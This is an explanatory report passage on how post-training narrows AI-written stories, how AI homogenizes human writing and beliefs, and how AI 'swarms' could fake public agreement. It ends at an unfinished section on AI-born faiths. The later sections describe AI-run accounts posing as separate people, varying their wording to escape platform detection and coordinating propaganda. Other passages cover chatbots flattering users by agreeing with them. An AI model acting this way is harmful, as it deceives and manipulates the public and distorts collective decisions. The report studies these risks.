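Human clichés are the most obvious explanation for the similarity, because a model that predicts the next word is more likely to produce patterns that are common in its training data. Rettberg and Wigers note that the festival plot resembles Hallmark's television films. A *New York Times* count found that in 40% of these films the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up. Summaries of such films are probably in the training data.

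But models are not especially repetitive before post-training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off 3,353 human stories partway through, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and had one open model, OLMo 32B, finish them at successive stages of its training. With only its basic training, the model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did, but after post-training it varied only about half as much as theirs.

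Post-training also reduced conflict. A classifier labelled the main emotion of each sentence in the endings to the *New Yorker* stories. Conflict accounted for about 20% of sentences in the human endings, 47% in the model's endings before post-training, and 7.5% afterwards. The share of emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45% after post-training. In other model families, post-training lowered the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity. It could explain why wars are missing from Rettberg and Wigers's stories, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare gpt-4o-mini before and after post-training.

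Post-training usually starts by having the model imitate sample answers, often written by other models. The model then learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Finally, it gets rewards for answers that pass some check. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much diversity two versions of a smaller OLMo model lost at each stage. One version had learned from sample answers by just two other models, and the other from a broader mixture.

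| Stage | Answers from two models | Broader mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating sample answers | −62% | −38% |
| Learning which answers are better | −4% | −23% |
| Rewards for passing checks | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The percentages compare variety of meaning with that of the model before post-training, averaged over 15 tasks that include maths and code as well as stories. Both versions ended up with nearly the same variety. Training on a narrow set of examples reduced variety early, while with broader examples more of the loss came from learning preferences.

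Training a model on human preferences can narrow its output because raters tend to like what is familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, calls this tendency typicality bias. Suppose a model would choose between three plots with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and training favours each plot in proportion to how common it already is. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. A second round gives about 87%, 11% and 2%, so the third plot nearly disappears even if no rater dislikes it.

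The lighthouse keeper is a real example of a small preference growing. Hamilton and Mimno could look for him in OLMo's training data because the data are public. The 11 words were rare in published novels and web pages, and fewer than 4% of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the sample answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the material for the final stage.

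Hamilton and Mimno suggest that the model learned to prefer the safest stories it saw, because many of the others involved adult content or copyrighted characters. Rettberg and Wigers likewise suspect that filters against violent content help explain why the Palestinian characters stand firm together instead of attacking anyone, and why the war is so distant in the Israeli stories. Neither team tested its explanation.

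Different companies' models may converge because they train on similar data or on one another's output. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities but could not check them because the companies keep their training data private.

In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for formulaic AI-written Chinese web fiction: models don't understand what each event does in a plot. They drew up 34 plot functions, such as "the hero is given a difficult task", and asked seven mostly Chinese models to find them in human-written passages. The best models scored 36%. This is weak evidence about writing, since many novelists would also struggle to label a text with someone else's 34 categories.

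### Why some studies find more variety

Thennal D K and Hatzel describe a dispute over whether post-training makes models more original. Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how many of a text's word sequences were new. They found that professional authors scored 66% higher than models and that post-training lowered the models' scores. Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure and found that post-training raised novelty above the average human level. Shypula and colleagues (2025) also found benefits from post-training when they measured variety in meaning.

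Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers measure. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training raised one version's score for variety of wording from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered its score for variety of meaning from 0.54 to 0.20. Researchers could therefore report a large gain or a large loss in variety from the same stories, depending on whether they counted words or compared meanings. *Echoes in AI* (2025), which examined 100 GPT-4 endings to a very short story by Franz Kafka, makes the same point about plots. Counting words would reveal that the endings keep mentioning a bakery, but would miss a plot turn that recurs in different words.

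Studies also differ in whether they count bad stories when measuring variety. Imagine that an untrained model writes 16 stories with 16 different plots, but only four are readable. After post-training, all 16 are readable and they share six plots. The number of plots has fallen from 16 to six if every story counts, but risen from four to six if only readable stories do. Shypula and colleagues measured variety among good answers, which helps explain their more favourable result.

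For shared narratives, plot and meaning are better to measure than word choice. Two countries can have the same national story even if one version says "village" and the other says "hamlet".

### Remedies that fail and remedies that might work

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes the software choose less likely words more often. Thennal D K and Hatzel tried five temperatures, from 0.2 to 1.0, on three training stages of a small OLMo model. At higher temperatures, the version trained only to imitate sample answers became clearly less repetitive, but the versions also trained on preferences hardly changed. Adjusting top-p, which controls how many unlikely words the software excludes, had no consistent effect.

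One would expect this if post-training has led the model to give its top choices very high probability. If it gives the name Elias a 99% chance, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers that only to about 96%. The same change makes every other word less predictable, and the text tends to become incoherent before the plot becomes original.

Telling the models what to avoid didn't help much either. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and asked for a story as different from them as possible. The models repeated themselves somewhat less, but their stories remained much closer to one another than to human ones.

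Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with rewording. They asked for metaphors in five new ways, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and many more answers were too unclear to classify.

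A more promising method is verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This can help because a model that always tells the same joke when asked for one may still know several others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states the underlying problem in its title and gives an example in which a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. Verbalized sampling leaves the random choice to ordinary software, which does it well.

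The probabilities may not be the useful part of verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for a list of answers, on questions with many correct answers. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, the plain list reached 93% coverage and the original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 78%. Listing answers to a factual question is much easier than inventing five different plots, so the benefit for whole stories could be smaller.

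Developers could instead change the training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) and *PRISM* (2026) both propose training a model to produce different kinds of answer on demand, but *PRISM* reports its benefits for maths and code rather than for stories. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the broader version of the model began as a copy of the narrow one after its first stage of training, and retraining it on more varied sample answers restored a median of 40% of the lost variety.

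Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that had skipped the first two stages of post-training. These models kept nearly all of their variety on story prompts, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the untrained model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for models that had gone through every stage.

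## Does AI draw people's beliefs together or split them apart?

Current AI systems could do either. Different companies' models write similar stories, so people who use them may come to write and think more alike. But chatbots can tailor their answers to each user and often agree with what the user already thinks, which could leave neighbours with different accounts of the same events. There is fairly good evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike, but the evidence about beliefs is weaker, and much of it comes from simulations without human participants.

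### Better stories, less variety

The best-known experiment used GPT-4, which is now a very old model. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask the model for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Compared with stories written alone, those by writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning mainly how publishable they seemed.

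The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. On a similarity scale of 0 to 100, access to one AI-generated idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to the average of its group. That is about 11% of the 8.1-point range among stories people wrote without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while the public gets less variety.

How much variety a whole population loses depends on how many people use AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this. Imagine picking two stories at random when a share *x* of writers use AI. Let *h* be the average difference between two unassisted stories, *a* the difference between two AI-assisted ones, and *m* the difference between one of each. The average difference across the population is then

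*D* = (1 − *x*)² · *h* + *x*² · *a* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) · *m*.

Suppose *h* and *m* are both 0.6 and *a* is 0.2. If 10% of writers use AI, *D* falls only from 0.6 to 0.596. At 50% it is 0.5, and at 100% it is 0.2. The second half of writers to adopt AI lowers *D* three times as much as the first half, so a study of early users would make the problem look small. The loss starts sooner if *m* is lower than *h*, as Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison of human and AI stories suggests.

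Nguyen and colleagues also collected stories and scientific hypotheses from people working with and without AI. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. In the examples they print, people suggested an artist erasing the stars, a huge cloud, and aliens draining the stars' energy, while all three of the model's answers involved dark matter. Variety fell most when the team assumed users copied the model's answers. It fell less when people edited an AI draft or had AI finish their own. A wider mix of models and more back-and-forth with the user also reduced the loss of variety.

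In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and science fiction when AI did more of the creative work. This shift is harmless in a short story for strangers, but it would be a serious loss in a town's account of a flood or a strike, which usually starts from what people there remember.

### Diwali with fewer rituals

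AI suggestions can also make the writing of people from two countries more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and then write an email asking their boss for leave. Just over half saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

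The average similarity between an Indian and an American text was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, where the maximum is 1. Software that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. On the email task alone, which didn't involve food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, where random guessing would score about 50%.

The Indian writers moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. When they wrote about Diwali without AI, the Indian writers often described worship rituals, such as prayers to the goddess Laxmi. With AI, they tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would fit many festivals elsewhere.

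### From the page into speech

Unscripted speech is a better test than writing of whether people have absorbed a model's habits, because speakers have to produce the words themselves, while a writer can accept a suggested word and never use it again. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, whose data now run to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they estimated how often people would have used it if ChatGPT had never appeared, by combining data on other words with a similar history.

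Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found a similar rise in AI-favoured words in conference talks. The use of "delve" in podcasts then fell to 15% below the estimate by the last six months of the data. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less. Less notorious words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed popular.

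The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. Without telling them, the researchers had the chatbot consistently use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

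### Sounding alike and thinking alike

These results show that styles are converging, but they leave open whether beliefs are too. People can share a vocabulary and still disagree about nearly everything, as rival parties in the same country do.

Agarwal and colleagues' study offers only very weak evidence about preferences. Without AI, 13 of 24 Indian writers chose an Indian public figure as their favourite, compared with 16 of 36 with AI. Three of the 24 and five of the 36 chose Christmas as their favourite festival. Chance could easily produce differences this small. The answers may also not reflect what the writers prefer, since somebody who lets the software finish "my favourite food is" with "sushi" may still prefer biryani.

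Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on language, perspective and reasoning in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They argue that models pull people towards the norms of wealthy, English-speaking populations, not towards a neutral middle. Much of their evidence concerns writing and the models' own output. Their evidence for changes in users' attitudes comes from the 2023 experiment with a biased writing assistant. They list the long-term effects on thinking as an open question.

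An assistant can shift people's attitudes without bringing them closer together. Suppose two people rate a policy at 30 and 70 out of 100, and an assistant moves both up by 10 points. They are now at 40 and 80, as far apart as before. When both move in the same direction, they converge only if the person further from the assistant's position moves more. If each instead moves a quarter of the way towards a position of 60, they end up at 37.5 and 67.5, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. The persuasion experiments give some reason to expect convergence, because people who disagreed with the model at the start usually moved the most. A single model that gave everyone the same opinion would then narrow the range of views, if people asked for its opinion.

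### A different story for each person

AI could also split people's beliefs apart, because chatbots often agree with their users. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) summarises recent findings on this tendency. Cheng and colleagues found that models often support a user's reasoning even when it goes against social norms. Jain and colleagues found that agreement increased most when a model had a stored profile of the user. If models treat politics in the same way, a trade unionist and a factory owner who ask why a strike failed may each get an explanation that suits them. The design of the Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory feature could detect such differences.

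Agreement on its own would mostly preserve existing differences. The people at 30 and 70 would stay where they were, perhaps with more confidence. They would move apart only if agreement pushed each of them further in the direction they already leaned, for example to 20 and 80.

Grisold and Schneider also simulated 50,000 group discussions about 50 controversial statements, using language models to play both the people and the chatbot. In each of several rounds, a simulated person rated a statement on a five-point scale and heard from one other simulated person and, in most versions, from the chatbot. Each simulated person could remember the last four exchanges. The researchers measured how far the final average rating was from the average in discussions without a chatbot.

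In mixed groups, a chatbot told to be neutral and given no information about the user changed the average by 0.069 points. One that disagreed with the user changed it by 0.123 points, or 0.211 if it also had a profile of the user. In like-minded groups, the neutral chatbot's effect rose to 0.123 points. Grisold and Schneider think it pulled those groups back from extreme positions, but their measure records the size of a change and not its direction. The measure also can't go below zero, so random variation alone would produce some apparent effect.

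Adding a profile raised the disagreeing chatbot's effect by about 70% in the simulation, but personalization made little difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people. This is a good reason not to treat simulated people as real ones. The tasks differed, but language models playing people may respond more strongly than people do to arguments that mention their profile.

### One chatbot, two towns

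When AI privately gives millions of people the same answer, they agree without knowing that they do, which isn't enough to let them act together. The answer becomes a public signal only if people know that the others received it.

Suppose the coastal towns of Upham and Norwick each have 1,000 adults and a crumbling sea wall. Repairing a wall takes 600 volunteers on the same day, and people will turn up only if they expect at least 600 to come. Every adult in both towns asks the same chatbot about the wall and gets the same answer, that their great-grandparents built it together in one summer and the town can mend it the same way. In each town, 800 people believe the story.

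In Upham, people read the answer alone and don't mention it. A convinced resident guesses that 40% of the town asked the question and that the story convinced 80% of those, which gives

1,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 320 volunteers.

That isn't enough, so in Upham all 800 stay at home. The chatbot has persuaded the same number of people in Norwick, but there they read their answers aloud at a town meeting and discover that they match. Everyone sees 800 hands go up, and the town repairs its wall.

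Upham could have managed without a meeting if its residents had known how widely their neighbours used the chatbot. If they had believed that 90% of the town had asked it and that it gives everyone the same answer, they would have expected 720 volunteers. A very popular assistant with a reputation for consistency could therefore work a little like a broadcast, even though each person uses it alone.

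A reputation for personalized answers would have the opposite effect. Residents who think the chatbot tailors its stories can't tell from their own answer what their neighbours read, even if everybody got the same words. Wrongly assuming that everyone got the same answer is just as bad. If the chatbot tells half the town to come on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, 400 people turn up each day, too few to repair the wall.

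Public discussion doesn't always help a story. If the chatbot had convinced only 300 people in Norwick, the show of hands would have exposed that too.

### How simulated groups settle on what everyone knows

Norwick had a meeting, but people often work out what others know from many small conversations. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, simulate this process with 500 agents that stand for people. The simulation contains no chatbot. Several competing items circulate, such as rival slang terms, and each agent has a certainty between −1 and 1 that other agents know each item. At every step, two neighbours in a social network interact:

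1. **Sending.** One agent sends an item to the other, usually one that it is confident others know.
2. **Responding.** The receiver accepts or rejects the item. If its own certainty is 0, it accepts half the time, and if its certainty is 0.5, it accepts about 92% of the time.
3. **Replying.** The sender may or may not see the response. If it sees none, it has to interpret the silence.
4. **Updating.** The sender's new certainty is 80% of its old one plus 20% of the response, which counts as 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A sender at 0.5 rises to 0.6 after an acceptance, falls to 0.2 after a rejection, and slips to 0.4 if it treats silence as neutral. The receiver becomes more certain of an item it accepts and slightly less certain of the others.

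Ye and colleagues assumed that senders in face-to-face groups miss 10% of responses and take silence as rejection. These groups usually settled on one common ground, although they averaged two with 16 competing items. The model assumed that senders in online groups miss half of all responses and treat silence as neutral. Online groups split into about two clusters with two items and about 12 with 16. Agents within a cluster agreed about what everyone knew, but the clusters disagreed with one another.

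The prediction depends more on how people interpret silence than on whether they are online. When senders missed half the responses but took silence as rejection, the population settled on a single common ground regardless of the number of items. When they took silence as acceptance and had 8 or 16 items to choose from, common ground could collapse, leaving many agents in no cluster. Ye and colleagues chose these settings as plausible illustrations and did not measure them in real groups.

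An agreeable chatbot could plausibly cause the same kind of mistake. Someone who tells a chatbot a version of the group's history and gets an approving reply may conclude that other people would approve too. In the simulation, agents with many items to choose from lost their common ground when they kept counting acceptances that nobody had given. But a chatbot also talks to everyone, unlike any member of Ye and colleagues' network. Yakura and colleagues ran a small simulation with a highly connected source that always used one word. The source spread its word much further than an ordinary speaker that also never changed its word, and the word reached agents who had no direct contact with the source.

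### When people's words become training data

The influence can also be circular. People repeat what a model wrote, their words enter the training data for the next model, and that model spreads the same ideas to more people. Sourati and colleagues point out that developers also train models directly on other models' output, so ideas can pass from one model to the next without people repeating them first.

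*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models mathematically how feedback between an AI and its users could fix a false belief in place. In the model, each user estimates a quantity from their own noisy measurements, and an AI combines the estimates and reports the result back to them. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating what they told it, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

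Let *u* be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and *v* the weight each user gives to the AI's. One trip around the circle multiplies the recycled confidence by

*n* × *u* × *v*.

With 100 users and weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the recycled confidence fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. With weights of 0.2, the product is 4. The recycled confidence then quadruples each cycle while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the random errors in the first few measurements outweigh all later evidence. Whenever the product is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value.

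With millions of users, almost any trust would be enough for lock-in, but only if the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averages their confidence, *u* is 1/*n* and the product is *v*, so lock-in happens only if users give the AI's stated confidence more than full weight. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows. They leave out the AI's other sources of evidence and users' fact-checking, both of which would work against lock-in.

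Their simulation replaced the users with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. These copies consulted another copy that could see all their opinions. On all four topics, taken from r/ChangeMyView, the 100 copies drifted to nearly the same view, close to one end of the scale. Copies of one model may agree more readily than people would.

Qiu and colleagues also studied real people's messages in about 838,000 conversations from a site that gave access to ChatGPT. Over about a year, the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The results for individual heavy users were less clear, with only two of six tests statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage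 evidence. The range of messages might also have narrowed because people had found particular uses for the chatbot, without any change in their beliefs.

The feedback loop between AI and human language can break. Speakers dropped the word "delve" and OpenAI's newer models used it less, partly because the word was easy to notice. People would find it much harder to recognise and avoid a plot that recurs in different words, such as the village festival that saves the town.

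## Can AI agents create a false appearance of agreement?

AI-run accounts can pose as many separate people who all agree. People who mistake them for a real majority may change what they say or do while keeping their private opinions. Experiments support parts of this idea, but by October 2026 researchers had no clear evidence that fully autonomous AI accounts were faking agreement on a large scale.

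### What a false majority can change

In Upham, 800 people were ready to mend the sea wall, but each expected only 320 volunteers. If 300 fake accounts had posed as residents and promised to come, anyone who believed them would have expected 620, enough for the job, and all 800 real volunteers would have turned up. If only 300 residents had been willing, the same promises would have brought out 300 people, too few for the job, and they would have been slower to believe the next appeal.

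Fake accounts can silence people more easily, because nobody has to turn up and be counted. Imagine a town forum with 100 members, of whom 60 think the town's founder was a crook and 40 revere him. Each member posts once a week, as long as at least a third of the posts they see agree with them. Both sides post at first, but then 90 fake accounts arrive to praise the founder, each posting once a week. The critics now write only 60 of 190 posts, or 32%, so they all stop. When the fake accounts leave, the critics see 40 posts admiring the founder and none criticizing him, so they stay silent. The town appears unanimous, although nobody's opinion of the founder has changed.

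The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this kind of process a spiral of silence. Real people differ in how many others must share their view before they will speak up, so a few stubborn critics might keep posting and draw the others back one by one.

### How AI swarms differ from older botnets

An AI swarm is a group of many AI-run accounts that act together while appearing to be separate people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly, as accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adjust to people's reactions in real time. They need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

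Older botnets mostly repeated scripted messages on fixed schedules. Platforms look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so a swarm of AI agents that varied its slang and posting times would be harder to detect.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about "synthetic consensus", which UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) describes as "the illusion that everyone agrees". A swarm could tell the same story in rival political communities, in the language each one uses, so that the story seemed to have support on both sides. It could also give each community a different version of events to keep them apart.

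A false appearance of agreement is persuasive partly because people reasonably trust a crowd more than one person. If 100 people each guess a number independently, and a typical guess is off by 10, their average is typically off by 10 / √100 = 1. If one operator writes all 100 guesses, the average is no more accurate than a single guess by that operator. A reader who thinks the guesses are independent will believe the average is about ten times more accurate than it is, even if the operator is trying to get the number right.

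Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms reward and moderate content, and they mention opposing trends, such as people moving to smaller groups. But they state without qualification that citizens follow peer norms more than evidence. The Quialana broadcast gives this some support. Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments count against it, since a chatbot that said other people agreed was less persuasive than one that supplied facts. But being told about a majority may have less effect than seeing what looks like one.

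### How large must a committed minority be?

A swarm might not need to look like a majority if a determined minority can change what everyone else does. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large their group was, but each group soon settled on one name.

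The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

In the team's model, people pick the name more likely to match their partner's, based on roughly their last 12 encounters. They switch once at least 7 of those 12 partners have used the new name. If 15% of the people they meet use it, they reach that threshold by chance only 0.07% of the time. The chance rises to 1.4% at 25% and 8.5% at 35%. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, so beyond a certain point the new name keeps spreading on its own. In the model, that point is 24.3% for large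 populations.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold isn't universal. Other models had suggested 10%, and studies of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% to 40%. The players also had no reason to care what a face was called, whereas people do care whether their founder was a crook. The team's model predicts that a slightly larger minority would be enough to change a convention that a group is attached to, but they didn't test this on people.

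If a quarter of the people someone meets must be fake, it would take 1,000 fake members to reach that share in a community of 3,000 real people, and 20 million in a country of 60 million. Small communities therefore look much more exposed than nations. Centola and colleagues suggest applying their findings to China's "50 Cent Party", whose members the government encourages to steer online discussion anonymously.

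### Conventions among AI agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a similar game played by language models instead of people. (Andrea Baronchelli also co-wrote the 2018 experiment and the swarm paper, so their agreement doesn't come from three separate research groups.) Each population had 24 copies of one model. Two copies at a time each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

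Every population agreed on a letter, and those made up of three of the four models did so in only about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. The accounts in a swarm might likewise settle on common habits without anyone giving orders.

The groups also had preferences that individual copies lacked. Offered Q or M with no history, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time. But after playing M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, a copy chose M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this pushed whole populations towards M, and a developer who tested only a copy's first choice would have missed them.

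The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the population had adopted. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the models, when asked, described a game against a single opponent. The best strategy against one opponent is to stick with the first letter that matches. If every copy had followed that strategy, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the population would never have agreed. This answers the charge of memorisation well, but it doesn't show that the agents resemble people, and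 the 2025 paper says it does not treat them as substitutes for people.

USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes another simulation that was closer to a propaganda campaign. Agents that knew only who their teammates were coordinated almost as well as agents that held strategy sessions and voted on a plan. They amplified one another's posts and converged on the same talking points.

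### Simulated populations

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated both the campaign and its audience. The audience was 200 artificial people based on the profiles of Reddit users, including each user's starting position and how often it had varied. For the campaign, 80 other agents argued for 50 rounds against the position most of the audience started with. Software classified every post as for, against or unclear.

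| Position the 80 agents promoted | Share of simulated people holding it at the end, without the campaign | With the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| For Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

In the abortion discussion, some of the shift outlasted the campaign. Opposition ended 5.5 points higher than it would have without the 80 agents if they left after round 30, but only 1 point higher if they left after round 10.

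The paper's explanations for these results are shaky. He and colleagues say that support for feminism withstood the campaign because the consensus behind it was stronger, but without the campaign that support ended at 79.5%, compared with 89.4% for capitalism. They also report that a campaign needs a critical mass, because 5 or 20 agents among 200 people had no detectable effect. Yet in another test, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised opposition in a population of 50 from 10.4% to 42.9%, so visibility may matter more than the number of agents. The Brexit simulation also doesn't match how British people remember the debate. Most of the simulated people started out against Brexit, but 81% ended with no clear position even when nobody campaigned.

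In their study of temperature forecasts, Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested how a belief spreads through a network of 30 agents. They gradually increased the share of agents that would never give up the belief until every agent held it, then reduced that share to zero, and the belief remained. Implausible forecasts took more pressure to establish but persisted just as firmly. In a borderline case, a forecast reached 67% of agents in a tightly knit network and 43% in a random one with the same number of links.

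Much of this follows from the set-up. The standard system prompt said that the agent tended to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did. Peers who hadn't accepted it had merely "not weighed in", so no one ever argued against it. The forecasts were always for the next day, which the experiment never reached, so no agent could check them against the actual temperature.

Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones. The critical share can be 2% or 67% depending on the model, so a researcher's choice of model partly determines the result. More importantly, a simulated person can't lose a job or a friend by disagreeing with the majority, and fear of such losses gives a false majority much of its power.

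### What investigators have found in real networks

In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They describe a ladder of four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct a set of fake personas that post in a coordinated way.
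3. AI agents adapt their messages and targets with less supervision.
4. AI agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work themselves.

The documented cases seem to belong on the lower levels. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, cites a Russia-linked bot farm that used AI and had 968 accounts on X before it was shut down in July 2024. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues mention a pro-government network in Rwanda that also used AI on X.

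The lack of evidence for swarms is only moderately reassuring, because investigators tend to catch the careless operators. In 2023, researchers were able to identify fox8, a botnet on X, because some of its accounts had posted a chatbot's refusals, which included the words "as an AI language model". A better programmer would have filtered those out. *More sophistication, less slop*, an analysis by the contractor Two Six Technologies of its own data, reports that pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X are behaving more like humans instead of flooding the site.

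### Can fake accounts win followers and trust?

Sceptics can point out that a fake crowd is useless if nobody sees or believes it. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result but reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust. They add that it depended on human staff, who are expensive and slow to test new approaches, and that AI removes those limits.

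Cheaper posts are only half the answer, because they don't create an audience. Fox8 offers a better answer. Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), a reprinted article by a member of the swarm paper's team, reports that Fox8's bots held realistic conversations with one another and with real users, which tricked X's recommendation system into showing their posts more widely, and that they gained many followers. But a follower may be another bot, and gaining followers doesn't show that the bots changed anyone's mind.

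Later researchers partly concede the point about trust. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect campaigns that mix people and AI to come before autonomous swarms, because people can supply local knowledge, established accounts and credibility. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post messages that AI has written for them. Platforms would find it hard to object to the accounts, since the owners are real and may well agree with what they post.

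A false majority may also reach people who never see it online. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio is still the most common source of news in the 38 African countries that Afrobarometer surveyed. But journalists, officials and religious leaders are more likely than most people to be online. If a radio host mistakes posts from a few hundred fake accounts for public opinion and reports this on air, the claim becomes a public signal. Listeners don't see the profiles or posting histories that might make them suspicious.

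Fake accounts can do damage even when people know about them. Suppose Norwick had organised its repair online, and 800 real residents had promised to come. A resident who suspects that 30% of the accounts are fake expects 800 × 0.7 = 560 volunteers, which is too few, and stays at home. If the others reason the same way, the wall goes unrepaired even though every promise was genuine. Schroeder and colleagues think some operators may welcome exposure because it can cause as much confusion as a successful deception.

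## Have AI systems produced myths or faiths that people follow?

Chatbots have produced at least one quasi-religious belief, Spiralism, that thousands of people appear to have adopted. It grew out of conversations with ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 and was already losing momentum by August. People also use the term "AI religion" for an old practice with a new interface and for a church whose known believers are AI agents.

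We can compare these cases by asking how much of the story the AI wrote, how many people adopted it, what they gave up for it and whether it lasted. Authorship matters because preachers have long used new technology to spread old beliefs, so an AI may spread a faith it didn't create. Sacrifice matters because giving up time, money or friends is better evidence of sincere belief than posting about the universe, which takes little effort.

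### The Spiral

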